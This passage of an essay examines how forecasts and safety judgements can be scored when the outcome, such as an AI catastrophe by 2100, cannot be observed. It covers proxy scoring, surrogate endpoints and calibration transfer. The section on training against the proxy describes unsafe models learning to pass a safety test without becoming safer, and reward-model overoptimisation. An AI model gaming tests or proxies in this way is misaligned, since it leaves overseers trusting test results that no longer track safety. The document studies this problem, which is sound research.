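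The assessor has made a mistake, and there are two possible explanations. If all the models were safe, we would see a 90% pass rate, and 71% is too low. We would also see that rate if unsafe models passed as often as safe ones. The audit would then provide no evidence about safety, and confidence should have stayed at 60%. The organisation can't tell which explanation is right from the assessor's probabilities alone, but it now knows to find out how often unsafe models pass, for example by auditing models with a planted ground truth.

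The records must include the models that failed. If the organisation deletes an assessor's final, lower probability whenever it shelves a model, the remaining records will show confidence rising with every audit, even if the assessor reasons perfectly.

Estimates of catastrophic risk have an unfixable version of the same problem. Suppose a researcher rightly gives a 10% probability to a catastrophe by 2100, with the risk spread evenly over the years. Each year without a catastrophe should lower the estimate a little. If none occurs by 2100, the total movement will be almost zero, while uncertainty will have fallen by 0.09, so the researcher will seem to have moved far too little. In the other 10% of cases, the estimate jumps to 100%, which adds about 0.9 to the movement and makes movement and the fall in uncertainty equal on average. But people may not survive to include those cases in the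 calculation.

Small revisions are a more immediate obstacle. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. A revision of ten percentage points contributes 0.01 (0.1 squared), so an organisation would need 300 such revisions. If researchers change their yearly estimates by only two points, it would need 7,500 revisions. Pooling estimates from many researchers helps less than it seems to, because they react to the same news.

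### What the test misses

Someone who never updates passes every version of the test, since both the movement and the fall in uncertainty are zero. So does someone who ignores half the evidence and handles the rest correctly. To catch either of them, we need an outside standard for how much a piece of news should change their beliefs.

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) compared models' forecast revisions with those of human forecasters on Metaculus. They gave small open models 1,613 pairs of a question and a relevant news story. The models often moved in the right direction, but much less than the human forecasters. This comparison doesn't require knowing the outcome, but it assumes that the humans reacted correctly. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) instead used notes kept by other models to estimate how much new evidence had arrived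 at each step. Across 12 models, forecasts improved about ten times as much at the steps with the most new evidence as at those with the least, which is roughly what good updating should look like.

Opposite mistakes can also cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, in experiments and in betting and financial markets. An assessor who overreacts to minor test results and underreacts to a serious failure could still show about the right amount of movement overall. Testing small and large revisions separately might reveal both errors.

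Noise in the reported probabilities causes the reverse problem by looking like overreaction. If each report contains an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$, every revision gains an extra $2\sigma^2$ of movement on average. To explain the volunteer forecasters' result, the errors would have needed a standard deviation of about 13 points near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. But when yearly revisions are only two points, random errors of two points would triple the measured movement. Independent noise pushes the Martingale Score down, so it can't explain the entrenchment He and colleagues found.

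A wrong starting point is the hardest error to detect. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, people who should have started at 50% started at 60% and then updated correctly. Even with 100 sequences, the movement test flagged them 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. A simpler test for drift in one direction flagged them 52% of the time, but these simulated people received enough evidence to become nearly certain of the answer. If the evidence about AI catastrophe stays weak, one researcher can start at 1% and another at 90%, and both researchers can pass both tests for decades.

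## Proxy and intermediate outcomes

A proxy outcome is something observable that people use in place of the outcome they care about. Examples include a later forecast, a patient's heart rhythm and the result of a safety test. We need a proxy to learn before 2100 whether a 1% or a 90% forecast of an AI catastrophe is closer to the truth.

### When a proxy keeps a score honest

As the proof for the Brier score showed, forecasters scored against a proxy do best by reporting its expected value. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, work out what this requires when the organisers use a proxy forecast $z$ between 0 and 1. Let $q$ be the report, and let $m$ and $v$ be the mean and variance of $z$. The expected score is

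$$\text{(1)}\quad E\big[(q-z)^2\big]=(q-m)^2+v.$$

The report affects only the first term, so the best report is $m$. An honest report is therefore best exactly when $m$ equals the forecaster's own probability. A proxy with this property is unbiased.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. The table shows the expected score (lower is better) against an unbiased proxy and against one that is ten points too low.

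| Proxy forecast | Report 60% | Report 70% | Report 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% or 75%, equally likely | 0.0125 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| 55% or 65%, equally likely | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 0.0425 |

The first proxy is always five points off, but forecasters still get the best score by being honest. With the second, a forecaster who wants a good score will learn the proxy's bias and say 60%.

A proxy has to be unbiased at every probability, not just on average. For example, a panel might say 70% when the correct probability is 90%, and 30% when it is 10%. Its errors would cancel out over a balanced set of questions, but forecasters scored against it would learn to be underconfident. A panel whose probabilities were too extreme would teach them to be overconfident.

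Some scores that fail with real outcomes work with the right proxy. Scoring a forecast by its absolute distance from the outcome rewards exaggeration when the outcome is 1 or 0. Scoring it by its distance from a proxy rewards honesty if the proxy's median equals the right probability, because the median minimises expected distance.

An unbiased proxy can be better than the outcome for comparing forecasters when there are only a few questions. Suppose the right probability is 70%, one forecaster says 70% and another says 90%. If they are scored against the outcome, the overconfident forecaster gets the better Brier score whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. If they are scored against the unbiased proxy in the table, the forecaster who said 70% always gets the better score.

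Witkowski and colleagues tested this on a year of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, with 426 forecasters and 98 questions. Their proxy was an exaggerated version of the average forecast $\bar q$:

$$\text{(2)}\quad z=\frac{\bar q^{\,2}}{\bar q^{\,2}+(1-\bar q)^2}$$

This turns an average of 70% into 84%. Exaggerating the average makes sense because people hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely. Two people each flip it once in private and see heads. Each should give the next flip a 68% chance of heads, but the two flips together justify 76%.

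The researchers took 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions, and tried to identify the better forecaster in each pair from 30 questions. They estimate that scoring against outcomes picked the right person 82% of the time, and scoring against the proxy 73%. With up to four questions, the proxy did slightly better. It fell behind with more questions, which suggests that it was somewhat biased, since extra questions average out noise but not bias.

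Proxy scores are also available for questions that are still open, so an organisation could use them to decide whose forecasts on those questions deserve more weight. In the experiment, they were as good for this as outcome scores from 30 other questions that had resolved.

The test did not examine whether people stay honest when their pay depends on the proxy. A proxy built from other people's forecasts also has the weaknesses of peer scoring, including errors that everyone shares. Proxy scoring passes on any bias in the proxy, whereas surrogate scoring rules, which also use peers' reports, try to correct for errors in the reference.

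### A chain of short forecasts

A later forecast is a natural proxy for a distant outcome. If future forecasters are well informed and update correctly, the martingale property makes their expected forecast equal to today's best forecast, so the proxy is unbiased. Organisers could therefore turn a question about 2100 into a chain of forecasts, each scored within five years. Today's panel predicts the 2031 panel's forecast, the 2031 panel predicts the 2036 panel's forecast, and so on.

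To see how errors build up, let $r_k$ be the forecast of panel $k$, with $r_0$ for today's panel and $r_n$ for the actual outcome (1 or 0). Suppose each panel reports the expected value of the next forecast plus an error $b_k$. Substituting each forecast into the one before gives

$$\text{(3)}\quad r_0=p+E\big[b_0+b_1+\dots+b_{n-1}\big],$$

where $p$ is the right probability given today's evidence. A chain from 2026 to 2100 in five-year steps has 15 links. If every panel runs one percentage point too high, a risk of 3% becomes a forecast of 18%. Independent random errors do less damage, because they partly cancel. With a standard deviation of one point each, they add up to about four points.

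If forecasts typically move by about five points in five years, organisers would need roughly 100 comparable, independent questions to detect a one-point bias in a single link. Expected errors in later panels also spread to earlier ones. If everyone expects the 2096 panel's forecast to be five points too high, each earlier panel gets its best score by making its own forecast five points too high as well. In the worst case, every panel forecasts 20% regardless of the evidence, and all of them get perfect scores except the last, which is scored against the outcome in 2100.

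A chain doesn't work for a catastrophe that would leave nobody to compute scores. The final panel would be scored only if the catastrophe didn't happen, so its best report is zero whatever it believes. The panel before it should then predict zero, and so should every earlier panel, back to today's. A chain is better suited to questions such as whether machines will do most paid work by 2100, where someone will be around to score either answer.

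A prediction of later opinion is also easy to mistake for the probability of an event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a standing panel of AI experts, whose average prediction was that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that events most closely matched a scenario of rapid AI progress. The institute's report first gave this figure as an ordinary probability, then restored the original wording after criticism. The predicted share and the probability can be very different. An average of 23% could mean that every expert thought there was a 23% chance of rapid progress that the whole panel would recognise, or that they were all certain that the evidence would be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario.

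*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that compares the forecasts of language models and people. While a prediction-market question is open, the benchmark was designed to use the crowd's forecast as a proxy for the outcome, scoring each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast the day before. Once the question resolves, the outcome replaces the crowd's forecast. A forecast of 30% would score 0.01 while the crowd was at 40%, 0.16 if the crowd moved to 70%, and 0.49 if the event happened.

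The justification for scoring against the crowd is that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date gets closer. But these temporary scores aren't comparable with final ones. A model that matches a crowd forecast of 40% scores zero today, but if the crowd's probability is right, the model's expected score when the question resolves is 0.24.

The temporary score also penalizes a model for being more accurate than the crowd. Suppose the crowd's forecast is 40% and the right probability is 70%. A model that forecasts 70% scores 0.09, while one that copies the crowd gets a perfect score of 0. If both were scored against the outcome, the more accurate model's expected score would be 0.21 and the copier's 0.30. This problem matters more as models improve. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*,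 by July 2026 one AI system ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, though the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that several models copied the market forecast when their prompt included it. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's and were identical on 26 of 122 questions.

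Copying the market is also a good strategy when forecasts are scored against real outcomes, because markets are hard to beat. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), compares the accuracy of 527 forecasters on resolved questions with that of the market price on the day their forecasts were due. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate. Dominus also reproduces a published market score using only resolved questions, so ForecastBench may have since dropped the crowd rule.

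### Surrogate endpoints in medicine and economics

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. A trial that waits for enough deaths can take many years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that, for a good surrogate, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The most demanding condition this requires in practice is that once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing their treatment does not improve our prediction of their outcome.

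A simple model shows why correlation isn't enough. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $S$ the surrogate, and $T$ the treatment (1 if the patient gets it, 0 if not):

$$\text{(4)}\quad Y=a+\beta S+\gamma T+\text{error}$$

If the treatment changes the surrogate $S$ by $\Delta$, its total effect on the outcome $Y$ is $\beta\Delta+\gamma$. Prentice's condition is that $\gamma$ is zero, so the whole effect passes through the surrogate. Even a near-perfect correlation between $S$ and $Y$ among untreated patients gives no information about $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is harmful and larger than the benefit $\beta\Delta$, the treatment improves the surrogate but makes the outcome worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

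The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The trial enrolled patients in whom the drugs had already suppressed the irregular beats, the surrogate outcome, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, more than doubled the death rate. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

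The same condition applies to AI if we treat safety training as the treatment, behaviour in tests as the surrogate, and harm after deployment as the outcome. It would mean that two models with the same test results are equally safe, however they were trained. A developer might have good evidence that test results predicted harm among earlier models, but no evidence that they do so for models trained with a new method.

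Economists often want to know a programme's effects long before its participants reach the end of their careers. In 2019, Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining many early results into a single prediction, which they call a surrogate index. They first use records of people whose long-term outcomes are known to estimate the average outcome $h(s)$ for people with early results $s$. They then apply this prediction to everyone in a new experiment:

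$$\text{(5)}\quad \text{estimated effect}=\bar h_{\text{treated}}-\bar h_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of people who have a job after 18 months also have one nine years later, compared with 40% of those who don't. If a training programme raises employment at 18 months from 30% to 50%, the index predicts a long-term gain of six percentage points (0.2 × 0.3).

The estimate is right only if three strong assumptions hold. The two groups in the experiment must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The programme must affect later results only through the early ones, as in Prentice's condition. A programme that pushed people into jobs that soon disappeared would break this assumption, since its participants would look successful at 18 months and do worse afterwards than the index predicts. Finally, the relationship between early and late results must be the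 same in the older records as in the experiment, and a recession could change that relationship.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job training experiment in California that had nine years of employment data. Using only the first year and a half of data, they accurately estimated the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years. The standard errors were 35% smaller than those from the long-term data, because the index removes some of the random variation in later employment.

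The result is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. Early and later employment are the same kind of outcome, and the first 18 months were a sixth of the period the index had to predict. No older records contain both the early signs of an AI catastrophe and the outcome, so nobody can estimate $h$ from data. An index would be more practical for predicting, say, a model's behaviour over two years from its first month of deployment, because developers can collect complete records on earlier models.

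### Early signs of AI catastrophe

Without such records, researchers can ask forecasters how they expect early signs to change their minds. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) presents the answers in a simple diagram. Each branch is an event that might happen before 2100, with an estimate of how much it would raise or lower the probability that AI causes human extinction by then.

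The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and turned their suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for how each would be resolved. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated the probability of each event and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or didn't happen. From these answers, the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which is how much its answer should change a forecaster's belief about extinction on average. They expressed this as a percentage of the value of knowing for certain whether extinction will happen.

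In an example from another Forecasting Research Institute study, a forecaster who puts the risk at 25% considers an event with a 20% chance. The estimate will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't, which average to 25% when weighted by probability. Measured by entropy, learning the answer removes about 5% of the forecaster's uncertainty on average. Another forecaster, who puts the risk at 1%, considers an event with the same chance and would move to 3.37% if it happens and 0.41% if it doesn't. That removes about 9% of the uncertainty on average, even though the revisions are much smaller in percentage points.

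| Question | Average value of information |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away important rights or freedoms from many people by 2030 | 3.55% |
| An AI must be disabled or destroyed after seeking power, by 2050 | 1.59% |
| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting sites | 0.28% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting sites (p = 0.025). But even the best of the interview questions had only about a sixteenth of the value of knowing the answer. These estimates are rough because they come from eight people, who made some of their forecasts in under a minute.

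More fundamentally, value of information measures how much forecasters expect to change their minds, and they could be wrong about what an event would show. Someone who believes that economic growth is a sign of imminent catastrophe would find growth figures very informative. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as questions resolve in 2030, whether forecasters revise their views as they predicted. This would show whether they understand their own reasoning, but not whether an event was a good proxy for extinction.

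The institute's other study looked for early signs that would settle a specific disagreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. They asked about existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. During the study, the worried group's median probability that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

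The discussion may explain little of even this small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The disagreement also doesn't seem to be due to a lack of effort or understanding. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

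Participants looked for "cruxes", short-term questions whose answers would change their views the most. The best one for narrowing the gap between worried participants and sceptics was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of one person from each group, the researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, leaving about 95% of the disagreement.

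It may seem odd that a gap can be expected to shrink at all, because neither person should expect their own forecast to change. The explanation is that they disagree about how likely the early sign is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worried forecaster puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%:

| | Chance of the early sign | Risk if it appears | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
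| Worried forecaster | 60% | 35% | 10% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Gap between them | | 29.5 points | 9.5 points |

The gap is now 24 points. The worried forecaster expects it to shrink to 21.5 on average, and the sceptic expects 11.5, because each thinks the other is more likely to be surprised. If they agreed on the chance of the early sign, both would expect the gap to stay at 24. Questions on which the two sides make similar short-term forecasts therefore can't be expected to narrow the gap, however important the events are.

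This helps explain why the real cruxes were weak. The two groups agreed on some major developments. Their median probabilities that AI would outperform humans in most economically relevant fields by 2100 were 88% and 90%. They disagreed much more about what would follow, with the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future at 2045 and the sceptics' at 2450. Events by 2030 are unlikely to settle a disagreement about the centuries after that.

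The groups also differed in which questions were most informative. The worried participants' tended to concern research on aligning AI with human intentions, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. Several early signs together might close more of the gap between the groups than a single sign would, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure how the signs are related, so nobody can simply add up their effects. For each group, one especially informative question was whether its own peers would change their minds, which again uses a later forecast as a proxy.

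### Training on the proxy

Even a proxy that has worked well can fail once a system is trained on it. Suppose a developer has a test that most safe models pass and most unsafe ones fail. The developer then trains all the models to pass the test, and many of the unsafe ones learn to pass without becoming any safer.

| | Before training on the test | After training on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
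| Unsafe models that pass | 4 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Share of passing models that are safe | 93% | 65% |

An assessor who learned from the earlier models that a pass means a 93% chance of safety was calibrated before the models were trained on the test, but is overconfident by 28 points afterward. The assessor and the test are the same, but training on the test is a new treatment, and Prentice's condition fails for it because a pass now indicates a lower chance of safety. The assessor can see that passes have risen from 61 to 92, but better models would also pass more often.

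In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured how this happens as optimisation increases. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, so that they would know the true score of every answer. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it and used those as proxies. In one set of experiments, a language model wrote many answers and the proxy picked the best. As they increased the number of answers to choose from, the true score closely followed

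$$\text{(6)}\quad R=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants that depend on the proxy. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, for example, the true score rises to 2.5 at $d=5$ and falls back to zero at $d=10$. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. Reinforcement learning against the proxy gave a similar curve with a slightly different formula.

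Larger proxy models, and proxies trained on more data, generally allowed more optimisation before the true score fell. A developer can also stop optimising when the true score peaks, but the proxy score doesn't show when that happens, so the developer needs the true score for at least some of the answers.

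## Does skill on questions that resolve carry over to those that do not

An organisation that has outcomes for some questions can also use them to choose its judges. It can find people or models with good records on questions that resolve, then ask them about the ones that don't. This relies on transfer, meaning that calibration learned on the first kind of question carries over to the second. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

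- The judge is calibrated on the questions we can check.
- The questions we can't check call on the same skill.
- So the judge is calibrated on those questions too.

A long enough record can show that the judge is calibrated on questions we can check, but the same-skill premise is much harder to establish. To see what the conclusion requires, let $q$ be the stated probability and let $y$ be 1 if the claim is true.

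$$\text{(1)}\quad \Pr(y=1\mid q,\ \text{resolves})=q$$

$$\text{(2)}\quad \Pr(y=1\mid q,\ \text{does not resolve})=q$$

The record shows line 1, but we want to establish line 2. Line 2 follows from line 1 only if, among claims given the same probability, those that never resolve are true as often as those that resolve.

Calibration on questions that resolve may not carry over to those that don't, even if an assessor reads the evidence equally well on both. Suppose that evidence about AI points to the right answer 80% of the time on questions about next year, but only 60% of the time on questions about 2050. An assessor who reads the evidence correctly and says 80% in both cases is calibrated on next year's questions and overconfident by 20 points on those about 2050. To avoid this, the assessor would have to know how much weaker the evidence gets, and people usually learn that from outcomes.

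### Thirty-eight resolved questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was partly a test of whether short-run accuracy is related to long-run forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

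This means nobody can yet use forecasters' track records to choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100 and the experts' 3%. The lack of correlation doesn't show that skill fails to transfer, because the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which would make a correlation hard to detect. The accurate forecasters might also have clustered around a correct estimate in the middle of the range, which would leave the correlation at zero.

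Participants had some skill, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

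The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A no-change rule gives every catastrophe a probability of zero, and it gets a perfect score each year until one occurs. Forecasters can therefore score very well on such questions without knowing anything about how likely a catastrophe is.

The questions closest to AI risk concerned AI progress, and here both groups did badly. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

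| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' success in forecasting AI progress doesn't show that their higher estimates of AI risk are also more accurate. They did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01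 million. One explanation is that experts tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI. Fast progress also doesn't settle how dangerous AI is. In the institute's 2023 study, the worried participants and the sceptics largely agreed about AI's future abilities but not about the consequences.

Later evidence also suggests that forecasting skill depends on the subject. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitics, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, describes the opposite pattern in the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical predictions mostly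 held up, while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on both what the technology can do and how governments respond to it, so a good record in only one of these areas isn't enough to show that a forecaster can estimate it well.

### Forecasts 25 years ahead

The longest test of human forecasters comes from questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored the forecasts after the last questions resolved in 2022. Participants estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, or to have their borders change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Some specialised in the subject, and others were well-educated generalists.

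| | Specialists' Brier score | Generalists' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists clearly beat generalists on proliferation but had no advantage on borders. Forecasts also got worse more quickly on borders, where the Brier score (lower is better) rose by about 0.005 for each extra year of horizon, compared with 0.002 for proliferation. Some skill still lasted on both subjects. Even on borders, both groups did better than a rule that assigned every case a probability equal to the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

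Most of the specialists' advantage on proliferation came from discrimination, the ability to tell which events will happen. The calibration part of the Brier score was only 0.002 or 0.003 for both groups on both subjects, which corresponds to a typical gap of about five percentage points between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. This is encouraging because it suggests that forecasters can lose much of their discrimination and still give roughly the right probabilities. But calibration was fairly easy here, because change was rare and 65% of all forecasts were zero. The figures also combine all three horizons, which could hide errors that grow over time.

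One such error involves adding up risk. If an event has probability $f$ in each of $T$ independent periods, the chance that it happens at least once is

$$\text{(3)}\quad 1-(1-f)^T.$$

A risk of 20% every five years becomes 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most participants who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later forecasts by too little. A forecaster with this habit could be perfectly calibrated at five years and much too low at 25, and no one could detect the problem from their short-run record.

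Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. It had 13 participants in 1988, including four proliferation specialists, and 34 in 1997, including 11 specialists. Participants spent about a minute on each country. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers, so the result for proliferation depends heavily on them.

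In 1997 participants also estimated the probability that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat:

| Horizon | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists gave nuclear war a lower probability than the other group did, and none had occurred by 2022, so they scored better on the 10- and 25-year forecasts. But both groups gave almost the same forecasts for 2047 and 2097, so those scores don't help us choose between their longer-range forecasts. The scores are also weak evidence of skill, because when a catastrophe doesn't happen, whoever gave it the lowest probability scores best, whether or not that probability was reasonable. If a war had broken out before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

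### AI forecasters in 2026

AI forecasters now do about as well as skilled people on questions that resolve soon. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench (p-values from 0.14 to 0.41). The superforecasters' forecasts are older, and the statistical adjustment that makes them comparable with the AI systems' forecasts becomes less reliable with time.

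*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes how much this shows. It argues that anyone can answer some of the benchmark's supposedly difficult market questions by looking things up, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It also points out that the systems might be copying market prices. The company has a commercial interest in this dispute, but its customers do ask about novel risks and subjects with little data, which are harder to look up.

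*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from a Metaculus tournament in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same questions. The bots scored −0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), where zero means that the teams were equally good. Their score had been −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Professionals still took the top four individual places.

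These results cover short horizons. Metaculus scored the bots in its spring tournament on 297 questions that all resolved between January and May 2026. Because a model can answer hundreds of questions in a few months, its short-run calibration can be measured more precisely than most people's, but this provides no evidence about whether the same skill carries over to forecasts for 2100.

Forecasting skill can drop when the type of question changes, even at short horizons. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that models were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Some models seemed not to fully understand the idea of a condition. The institute is working on a new test, and experts expect gradual improvement.

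Alexander also describes AI progress as an anomaly that people and AI forecasters keep underestimating. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, that year. AI had solved one by November. A single surprise is weak evidence, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the models' skill on other topics did not fully transfer to questions about AI.

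### Training on outcomes

Researchers can test transfer more directly by training a model on one kind of question and measuring its calibration on another. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer a question and state its confidence $q$. With $c=1$ for a right answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward was

$$\text{(4)}\quad R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

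If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\text{(5)}\quad p-\big[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true chance that it is right. The logarithmic score would not work in place of the Brier score, because a answer certain to be wrong could then earn more than a plausible one. With accurately stated confidence, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given 0% confidence, would earn zero.

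The researchers trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested the model on six other sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. They compared their method with a reward for correct answers alone, and with adding a separate system to estimate that model's confidence. These are the calibration errors in percentage points:

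| Method | HotpotQA | Average of six other sets |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53 | 40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 37 | 46 |
| The same, with a simple probe of the model's internal activity | 10 | 38 |
| The same, with a second model trained on the Brier score | 9 | 33 |
| The same, with a second model trained on the logarithmic score | 7 | 24 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 3 | 21 |

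Rewarding calibration halved the model's calibration error on unfamiliar questions, so part of what it learned transferred. But the error was still 21 points, compared with 3 on HotpotQA, so anyone judging the model by its HotpotQA results would have expected much better calibration. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error is often still high outside the training subject.

The errors of the probe and the two second models were within three points of one another on HotpotQA, but ranged from 24 to 38 on the other sets. Two judges with almost equally good records can therefore differ greatly on new questions, and one can't tell from the records alone which judge to trust.

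The training in Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used real events. The researchers generated 5,120 yes-or-no questions from news published before a cutoff date, had a larger Qwen model forecast the answers, and rewarded it with the logarithmic score. The events had already happened, but the model saw only earlier news. Most of the gain carried over to questions that people had written independently for Metaculus:

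| Test questions | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 generated from later news | 0.243 → 0.198 | 17.3 → 6.0 points |
| 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 21.8 → 10.4 points |

This is good evidence of transfer to later events and to differently written questions, but it isn't evidence of transfer to events in the distant future, because the training questions were about events only days or weeks away.

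The choice of scoring rule also affects what a model learns. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B on questions resolving within 7 to 90 days, using five strictly proper rules, all of which reward honesty. Calibration error was 11.0 points before training. After training, it ranged from 4.3 with the logarithmic score to 9.5 with a rule that puts most weight on forecasts near 50%. Most of these figures come from a single training run per rule, so small differences may be due to chance.

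A scoring rule that puts little weight on errors near zero barely rewards a model for distinguishing 1% from 0.1%, a difference that matters for rare catastrophes. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for such events, but Turtel and colleagues limited all forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% in both studies. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2050 was 0.03%, which is below that range, so these models could not learn whether a forecast that low is reasonable.

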